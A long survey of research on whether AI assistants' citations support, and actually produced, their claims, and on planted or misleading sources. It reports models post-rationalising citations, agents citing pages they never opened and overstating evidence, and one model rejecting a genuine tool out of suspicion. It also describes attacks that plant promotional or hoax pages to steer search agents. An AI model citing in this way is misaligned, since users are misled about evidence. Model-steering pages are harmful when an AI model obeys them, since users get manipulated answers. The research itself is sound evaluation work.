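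Automatic graders become less trustworthy when a system uses them to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the factual questions, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6.

### Support rates since 2023

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that the cited sources fully supported only roughly half the sentences from early commercial generative search engines, which answer in prose (reported in *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). More recent figures vary widely, partly because researchers use different counting rules.

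Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup to test whether sources support the medical answers that models give. They had GPT-4 write 1,200 questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a medical forum on Reddit, and posed them to five models. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source in the answer. A statement counted as supported if any of those sources supported it. This rule is more lenient than ALCE's, which judges each statement only by its own citations.

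Even so, about 30% of statements from GPT-4 with web search had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Across all five models, about 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support. The other four models had no search, and only 40% to 70% of the web addresses they gave worked.

The two figures for GPT-4 with search suggest that its unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. More than half of its answers were fully supported, even though 30% of its statements were not. If unsupported statements were spread at random and GPT-4's answers averaged about 4.6 statements, as answers did in a sample that a doctor checked, only about a fifth of answers would be fully supported (0.7^4.6 ≈ 0.19).

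*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results. A judge model called HallOumi classified 47.1% of 12,175 cited statements on medical topics as supported. It was stricter than human graders, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated a true rate of 56.7%. Uncorrected errors can bias the result because they may not cancel out. For example, a judge that wrongly rejects a fifth of supported statements and makes no other errors will produce a rate of 48% when the true rate is 60%.

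Another 4,996 factual statements in the Overviews had no citation. ALCE gives an uncited statement a recall of 0, and counting them that way would lower the corrected figure to about 40%. The rate for cited statements varied little with question difficulty, from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions. They checked whether each link worked, then had an LLM judge decide whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked.

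| Model | Page on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 45.2% |
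| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Most of the cited pages would look convincing at a glance, but the scoring was strict. The judge saw one page at a time, so a claim that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. A citation at the end of a passage was also treated as covering every uncited sentence before it, even if it applied only to the last one.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims with support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. With more pages, the models may also have written more sentences that draw on several pages at once, which would score lower when each page is checked separately. The experiment does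 not separate these explanations.

Most of the questions came from published benchmarks, whose own marking schemes give very different results. DeepResearch Bench was one of Onweller and colleagues' two sources of questions. Rao and colleagues report that under its original scheme, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

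*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where errors begin in three open-source systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are language models with their own tasks. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with people on the type of error in 76% of a sample of 50 sentences (κ = 0.62). Two people working separately agreed with each other at κ = 0.71.

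The report that a user reads may thus be third-hand. In AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts copied from single pages had lost context they needed, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the researchers' notes contained a mistake. Most errors in the final report still began with the orchestrator, which often dropped citations that its material already had. Hallucinations, meaning claims that went beyond the agent's own input, made up about 31% of AI-Q's errors and 95% of TrajectoryKit's. A typical case in TrajectoryKit was a precise statistic attached to a page that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality.

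Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain may be due to chance.

**Chat assistants.** *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial share of claims had no support in the cited pages but were supported by other search results that the assistant never cited, so a claim its citations don't support is not always invented. Other claims had no support in either and may have come from parametric memory.

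For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs, and professional journalists graded the answers. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by the broadcasting association AIB, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 45% had at least one significant problem of any kind. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. These percentages count whole answers, so they aren't comparable with rates for single statements.

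### When the passage is weaker than the claim

The fourth statement in the example, that the forger had finished by 767, would be too strong even if the model had cited Coleman, who gives 757–767 only as the most probable date. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "citation laundering" for this kind of error, where a real and relevant source makes an exaggerated claim look justified. The paper's test, ForceBench, covers five kinds of exaggeration.

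| What changes | What the passage supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk of disorders in the child | It results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial compared two drugs in children with prolonged seizures | The trial's result holds for patients of all ages |
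| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It has nine now |
| Number | Ebola's reproduction number is typically 1.5 to 2.0 | It is 2.0 |

Each item in ForceBench has one passage and two claims, a careful one that the passage supports and an overstated one that differs in a single respect. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidates (κ = 0.78), and 198 pairs made it into the final test. A grader should give the careful claim the higher score. The main measure is

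violation rate = pairs in which the overstated claim scores as high or higher / all pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash as judges. With an ordinary instruction to decide whether the passage supports the claim, the judges had a combined violation rate of 47.2%. The rate fell to 24.5% when they were told to check whether the passage justified the claim at its full strength, and listing the five kinds of exaggeration did not change it. The rate was 50.9% when they were told to concentrate on matters such as the source's authority and the clarity of the writing.

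Counting the words that the claim shares with the passage gave a violation rate of 32.8%, lower than the judges' rate with the ordinary instruction. The judges' result is not as bad as it seems, because ties count as violations, and judges with only a few labels to choose from will often give both claims the same one.

Nearly all the failures under the stricter instruction were ties. Judges scored each claim 1 if they accepted it and 0 if they rejected it. The careful claim scored 0.754 higher than the overstated one on average, almost exactly the share of pairs that the judges ranked correctly. This average would have been lower if they had often preferred the overstated claim. Some ties may come from rejecting both claims, so the 24.5% failure rate is not the share of exaggerations that judges accepted. It also isn't an estimate for everyday citations, because Wang and colleagues chose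 passages that are easy to overstate.

Historians make a similar check against overreading a document. A historian citing Coleman's introduction would keep the words "most probably" and would not narrow 757–767 to a single year. The historian would also ask whether Coleman's evidence from the Donation's vocabulary justifies even "most probably", whereas ForceBench does not test whether the passage's own claims are justified.

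The historian is also stricter about attribution. When only one author reports a fact, the historian must name that author in the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues' test adds "according to" to the model's statement before checking it, so an answer that states the fact outright still passes.

It also helps to know whether a writer has quoted a document, summarised it or drawn an inference from it, since an inference leaves the most room for overreading. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 11 models could trace each sentence of a text to particular sentences in its sources and label the relationship. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best overall, scored 65 out of 100 for finding the right sentences but only 39 when the label had to be right too. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, and all the models tested are now old.

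### A perfect score from a worthless source

Suppose a model retrieves only the bare translation of the Donation and cites it for the false claim that "Constantine granted Sylvester Rome, Italy and the western provinces." The passage fully supports the claim and the citation is relevant, so recall and precision are both 1. The claim would also meet ForceBench's criteria, because the forger wrote without hedging.

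Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it is an even simpler way to get almost perfect citation scores. ALCE detects this with separate measures of fluency and correctness, but it can measure correctness only because its questions come with reference answers, which chatbot users seldom have.

In designing their tests of support, Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of the source to other measures, and Wang and colleagues excluded its authority from ForceBench. Abbas and colleagues point out that a support score also can't show whether the model used the passage or answered from parametric memory and then found a passage that fit. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates a source's support for a claim from its adequacy, which depends on the study's design, date and population and on the institution behind it. A few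 evaluations now score the two separately, including *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026), which covers four assistants.

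## Did the answer come from the source it cites?

Scholars should not cite a work they have not used. A historian who knows Paul Scheffer-Boichorst's German study of the Donation of Constantine only through Coleman's introduction should cite Coleman, perhaps adding that Coleman relies on Scheffer-Boichorst. A footnote to Scheffer-Boichorst alone would suggest that the historian had read the study, and it would hide any mistake Coleman made in summarising it. If Coleman's summary was accurate, checking the claim against the study would not reveal that the historian had not read it.

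A language model can break the same rule by answering from parametric memory and citing a document that had no part in the answer.

### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation must be correct, and the cited document must be one that the system retrieved and that causally affected the statement.

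Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and receives two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. If it had the answer from training and then picked a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. The user sees the same text in both cases. A model that merely matches words might also cite the nightlife document because "Berlin" appears in it, and that citation would be incorrect as well as unfaithful.

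The answer alone cannot show whether it came from the cited document, so researchers alter the documents and see how the output changes. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the document should make the model change its answer or draw on something else, while adding irrelevant material should leave the citation unchanged.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tried the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources in its answers. They took a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four words, added it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the same question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document came from an unrelated search, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously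 uncited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available. The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on one based on other web pages.

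Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching as they normally would.

A moved citation does not conclusively prove post-rationalisation. The edited passage contains words from the claim, and the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may be following that instruction, and they did not check by hand how often this was the case.

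### Changing the fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues used the first test, which concerns the answer itself, in a method they call counterfactual value substitution. It works as follows for the question "When was the first Apple iPhone made?"

1. The model reads five retrieved passages and answers 2007, with citations.
2. A program looks for a number that occurs in both the answer and the passages but not in the question. Here it finds 2007.
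3. The program replaces 2007 with a false date, 1967, in all the passages and their titles.
4. The model answers the question again, using the edited passages.
5. If it answers 1967, it followed the passages. If it answers 2007, it used parametric memory, because the passages no longer contain that date. If it gives neither date, the program discards the case.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, which is absurd but matches the text it was given. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, the same model answered 1037, but it cited two passages in which the program had changed the date to 1866.

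Abbas and colleagues put 800 questions to each of six open models and calculated

memory rate = answers that keep the original value / answers that the test can classify.

In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Kept the original value | Memory rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
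| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

These are all small models from 2024. Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, though the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is nearly double that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four models with more than 1.5B parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

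The rates also depend on how far the program moves the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the memory rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at the usual 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting a date that is off by a century may be good judgement, so Abbas and colleagues describe the result as resistance to contradicting evidence and regard the rate at the smallest change as the best measure of provenance.

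Earlier experiments disagreed for a similar reason. In a 2021 experiment that swapped names in a passage, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment that supplied fluent false passages, models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence.

Small errors in the procedure can also distort the rates. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to edit the titles of passages, so a model could still read the true date there. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate also varied with the prompt, from 5.4% with no worked examples of cited answers to 12.6% with four.

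Three annotators who did not write the paper judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the program's classifications. Their majority view matched the program on 82.8% of the answers it had classified (κ = 0.66), slightly higher than the agreement among the annotators themselves. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program classified the answer as coming from the passages, while the annotators thought it came from memory.

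Most of those 18 answers gave the false value along with an objection to it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, Qwen2.5-14B gave the planted year, 2029, but warned that the passages might contain an error. About a quarter of its answers followed this pattern, which was almost absent in the other models. A historian would probably prefer such an answer to one that followed either the passages or the model's memory without mentioning the conflict. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

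The test has a more basic limit, because it shows which source prevails when memory and the passages disagree. When they agree, as they normally do, the edited run gives only indirect evidence of where the first answer came from. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without passages, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. It may still have produced some of those 191 original answers from memory. Conversely, a model may have used a passage the first time and relied on memory only when the edited date conflicted with it. The true rate of post-rationalisation could therefore be higher or lower than the memory rate.

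### Why checks of support fail

Abbas and colleagues next tested whether a checker could identify answers that came from the model's memory without editing anything and asking again. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

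Entailment models, the usual automatic test of support, averaged 0.51. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the test. That reasoning is sound for ordinary use. If the passages give the Seljuk date as 1037, they support the answer "1037" whether it came from them or from the model's memory.

But it does not explain the result of this experiment, in which the checkers read the edited passages. Qwen2.5-7B gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them still contained the value in the answer. An entailment model should have detected the contradiction, but it gave these answers a higher average support score than the answers from the passages. Three other entailment models did little better. The experiment therefore shows that these checkers miss a changed number. A better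 checker would detect the contradiction here, but in normal use, when memory and passage agree, there would be no contradiction to detect.

The comparison covered ten methods, which fall into four groups.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| The same change, averaged over the sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
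| How much the answer depends on individual passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Support for the answer, or the model's preference for it | 0.46–0.51 |

For the best group, the researchers run the model with and without the passages and compare the probabilities it assigns at the position of the date. If the model already predicts 1037 confidently without the passages, the answer more likely came from memory. Removing one passage is less informative, because another passage or the model's memory can supply the same date.

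Even the best methods mostly detect what the model could have answered unaided, and that is different from what it used. They are also too inaccurate to act on. Suppose a system marks suspicious citations, and missing an answer from memory costs c times as much as wrongly marking a sound citation. Marking is worthwhile only if

share of marks that are correct > 1 / (1 + c).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, marking helps only when more than half the marks are correct. The highest share was 45%, for Qwen2.5-14B. Marking can help if a missed case is several times as harmful as a false alarm, but even at three times as harmful, it brought no benefit for three of the six models.

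### Inside the model

Other researchers have looked for an answer's origin in the model's internal calculations. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to find which parts made it add a citation. An early step matched the name in the question, such as Uganda, with the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer had less influence on whether it cited the document than they would have expected if citing depended on using the document.

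Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. So answering and citing can be partly separate processes, at least in this one small model on questions with one-fact answers.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, examined how a model chooses between memory and a passage. Suppose a model answers "Paris" without any passage. The researchers give it one passage that names Paris and, in a separate run, a version that names Rome. At each layer of the model, they subtract one internal state from the other:

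δ = h(Rome) − h(Paris),

where h is the list of numbers that the layer has computed by the end of the prompt. The size of δ predicted well whether Llama-3.1-8B would keep its own answer or adopt the passage's, with an AUROC of 0.96 on 112 questions. Its position along a single direction, which the researchers had derived from other questions, predicted this much less well (0.59).

That direction was more useful for changing the choice. Yu and colleagues shifted the internal state of OLMo-2-7B along it, which made the model switch answers in 215 of 500 cases where it had first answered from memory. The model's accuracy remained at 97.4% with passages that agreed with its memory.

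These diagnostics require researchers to create a conflict between the model's memory and the passage. Yu and colleagues state that such conflicts do not show where an answer came from when memory and passage agree, as they normally do for a user. They also tested only small models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters.

### Evidence from current models

The nearest equivalent for frontier models is *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026). It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on questions that all five could answer correctly from memory, but supplied a document that argued for a wrong answer. On most of the question sets, the models usually adopted the wrong answer, and only about a third of all responses mentioned a conflict. In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible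 documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Luo and colleagues also graded whether responses distinguished the document's claims from the model's own, and found that they did this less well when the document was more formal. The models had only one document at a time, so the study does not test whether a model cites the right passage out of several.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) recorded whether models opened the pages they cited. On one set of research questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Each model wrote 65 reports. Luna wrote 45 of its reports without opening any page, and Sonnet 5 wrote 44 that way. The models may have seen parts of the pages they didn't open, because search tools return excerpts. Luna's typical excerpt was 585 characters,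 about a short paragraph. A scholar who relied on so little would risk missing the qualifications in the rest of the work.

Giving the models the full documents only slightly reduced the share of conclusions that went materially beyond the evidence. Adding an instruction to match each claim to the evidence cut that share from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking ten scientific documents for each of 47 questions. Over 90% of GPT-5.5's citations and all of Claude's were to documents that the organisers had marked as relevant. But an LLM judge rated only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Claude's as supported by the cited documents. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mainly from memory. They may be right, but a model can also make unsupported claims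 by misreading a document or drawing too much from it.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports that at most about 5% of the addresses cited by deployed chatbots came from parametric memory rather than the search results. A model can still choose an address from the results after deciding on its answer. None of these studies changes a fact in a passage and then checks the citation, so they do not give a rate of post-rationalisation for current models. The substitution test requires only control over the passages, so researchers could run it on closed models.

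### Does the origin matter if the claim is true?

A user who wants a date may not care where the model got it, as long as the date is right and the user can confirm it in the cited passage. Scholars, too, often write a sentence first and look up the reference afterwards.

Abbas and colleagues reply that a passage has no power to confirm a claim it did not produce. Their point is easiest to see in terms of probability. For someone who sees only that the model found an agreeing passage,

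new odds that the claim is true = old odds × P(agreeing passage | true) / P(agreeing passage | false).

Suppose the user initially gives the claim a 75% chance of being true, which is odds of 3 to 1. If a model looking for a source that agrees can find one for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones, finding one raises the odds only to about 3.6 to 1, or 78%. On the open web, where someone has published almost every common error, the model may well find agreement almost as often for false claims as for true ones.

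The cited passage still has value, and the reply is too strong if it denies this. Coleman's argument for 757–767 is equally good however a model came to cite it, and a user can read it and judge it. If the model's memory did not come from Coleman or from anyone who copied him, the agreement could count as corroboration, though users have no practical way to check this. But the user cannot assume that the model weighed the evidence before answering. If it remembered 757–767 and looked for a source that agreed, nothing would have prompted it to mention Renna's wider range.

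Where an answer comes from also matters when the evidence changes. Qwen2.5-7B was right to keep 1037 for the Seljuk Empire, because the researchers had planted the other date. If the edit had been a correction, such as a new safe dose for a drug, a model that behaved the same way would have given the user the old dose and cited the page that corrected it.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. This would follow the scholar's rule, but the system would first have to identify which of its answers came from memory.

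## Can models tell where a document comes from and whether it is genuine?

A model can mislead the reader even when it cites a passage that it really used and that supports its claim, because the document may not be what it appears to be. External criticism aims to detect such documents. People judge a document's origin partly from what surrounds the text, such as a letterhead, a title page or the collection that holds it, but a language model usually receives much less of this context.

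### Which clues reach the model

| Clue | What a historian learns from it | What happens to it in retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Who is responsible, and whether the name fits the text | The name is often only at the top of the page, so most passages lack it |
| Date | Whether the text is close to the events it describes | It often stands apart from the text, and may record only the latest edit |
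| Edition | Which version this is, who edited it and what they added | The title page and preface become separate passages |
| Custody | Whose hands the document has passed through | At most, the web address remains |
| Material form | Whether the paper, handwriting, seal or layout suits the supposed date | It disappears when software converts the page to plain text |
| Anachronism | Whether words or facts are too late for the supposed date | It survives if the revealing words are in a retrieved passage |

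A system that retrieves only parts of the Donation of Constantine could not reproduce all of Valla's arguments against it. The word "satraps" is suspicious in any passage that contains it, but his point about Constantinople depends on a contradiction between two passages, and a system that retrieves only one of them cannot detect it.

Designers decide how much of the missing information to put back. The basic prompt in Abolghasemi's *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (2026) contains the text of ten documents, each labelled only with a number. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) also supply web pages as numbered plain text. They argue that current models have no built-in mechanism for telling sources apart, because the attention layers treat all words alike. A model can still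 use an author's name if it appears in the text.

Search agents often get more information. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent each result's web address, title and short search-engine summary, plus the page text where available. For about 30% of the ordinary results, paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left the agent with little more than the summary.

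### A true text in a misleading edition

In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Lorna Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book of 1938, first appeared. ChatGPT first named the book's publisher, Julius Streicher, as its author, although Ernst Hiemer wrote it. In a later session it offered a link to what it called a scholarly resource. The link led to a file on the Internet Archive, which Waddington recognised as a neo-Nazi edition with a preface that honours Streicher as a martyr.

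The text and the edition need to be judged separately. If the file reproduces Hiemer's words exactly, it is good evidence of what German children read in 1938. The preface is evidence only about the people who reissued the book. A historian would compare the reprint with a 1938 copy before quoting it, since editors with a cause may cut or add passages. Waddington does not say whether these editors did. The description "scholarly resource" was false even if the text is accurate.

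A test of support would miss this error, because the file would contain any sentence a model quoted from it. Cutting the file into passages could also hide the problem from the model, because the preface would be in one passage and Hiemer's story in the others. The web address doesn't help much either, because the Internet Archive hosts both library scans and files uploaded by the public, so its name does not identify who prepared an edition.

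Waddington also met the opposite error, in which the document was genuine but the model misattributed it. Asked to analyse a passage from *Mein Kampf*, Gemini ascribed it to *The Future of War* by Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and interpreted it accordingly. These individual cases do not show how often such errors happen.

### Pages that someone planted

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours, he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Claude did not, according to Futurism. Some of the other chatbots occasionally noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line stating that it was not satire. They seemed to accept this,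 although a page's statement about its own sincerity deserves even less trust than a signature.

Nobody else had written about the subject, so Germain's claim had no competition. A reporter at Business Insider later tried to take his title with a page of her own, but failed. Germain suspects that his BBC article exposing the hoax had helped his claim, because the article repeated it while explaining that it was untrue.

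A more serious hoax included warnings that it was fake. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which her team described in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the warnings: the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the papers thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states that it is entirely made up. By April 2024, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all treating the condition as real. Some scientists also cited the preprints, presumably without reading them.

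Several of these warnings were in the author line, the funding statement and the acknowledgements, which a passage about symptoms would leave out. That may be why the chatbots missed them. The chatbots may also have learned the term in training, and the hoax alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

In a controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues asked 13 newer models 44 questions that called for a recommendation in health, finance, law or consumer technology. They replaced one or more of the top search results with invented pages promoting a particular product or service, and counted the attack as successful if the model's final answer recommended that product or service. The overall attack success rate was 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini, 21.2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash.

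Tricks that exploited differences between what people and software see on a page had average success rates below 3%. A single page posing as an institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, and the rate was higher when several planted pages agreed. False credentials in plain view were therefore more dangerous than hidden text. The experiment always put the planted pages at the top of the results, so these are not rates for everyday searches.

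Claude may have achieved its perfect score without recognising the pages as forgeries. A further test, in which models had to decide whether to install software add-ons, suggests that general suspicion played a part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything. Suspicion of this kind catches forgeries but also rejects genuine sources, as Père Hardouin did when he ascribed Vergil to medieval monks. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

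A model may be able to recognise a bad document and still rely on it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested deep-research agents, in six open-source configurations and one commercial system, on credible-looking but misleading material that models consistently identified as misleading when asked. Even limited exposure could lead the agents to put the false conclusions in their reports. Instructing the agents to verify evidence as they worked reduced the problem, as did having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, but the two measures together did not eliminate it. Part of the difficulty, then, is that nothing in ordinary research prompts the agent to check whether a document is misleading.

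### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of large-scale planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It does no original reporting and republishes Russian state media and sympathetic commentators, as Axios explained in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the intended readers were machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

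*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this account. It objects that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones, and grouped answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. In April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

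Their main evidence is that all 34 answers that cited the network came from the ten narrowly worded prompts. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none, though they would have produced about eight if citations had been spread evenly. The pattern is clear, but the sample is small. Copilot also gave almost all of the 34 answers, so the result applies more to that product than to chatbots in general. Of the 30 answers that cited the network without endorsing its claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

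The two explanations are compatible. A publisher can fill a void on purpose, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states do this. Lawfare likewise attributes some failures to stories that spread until they reached search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. A chatbot's answer looks the same in both cases, so counting answers cannot show what the publisher intended.

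Data voids make chatbots much less reliable. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation research group GDI, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream outlets had ignored them. Claude repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. GDI counts a claim as repeated even if the model adds a warning. By its other figures, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all answers and Mistral in about 34%.

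GDI asked models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral once answered "Yes" and cited the Russian Ministry of Defence without any caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and, in a sound piece of external criticism, added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry. But Mistral sometimes handled the question well too. Over eight attempts, its answers ranged from stating the capture as fact to finding no evidence for it.

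The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), does not fully support either side. It collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and these citations were most common on well-documented subjects, where the data-void explanation does not apply. The assistants rarely mentioned the state connection, although their answers were generally factual.

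So the network's direct influence through search appears to be small, and the language of the question matters more. None of these studies measures the network's influence through training data, the original meaning of "grooming". Measuring that would require training comparable models with and without the network's articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the network's sites from the model's training data, but as a precaution.

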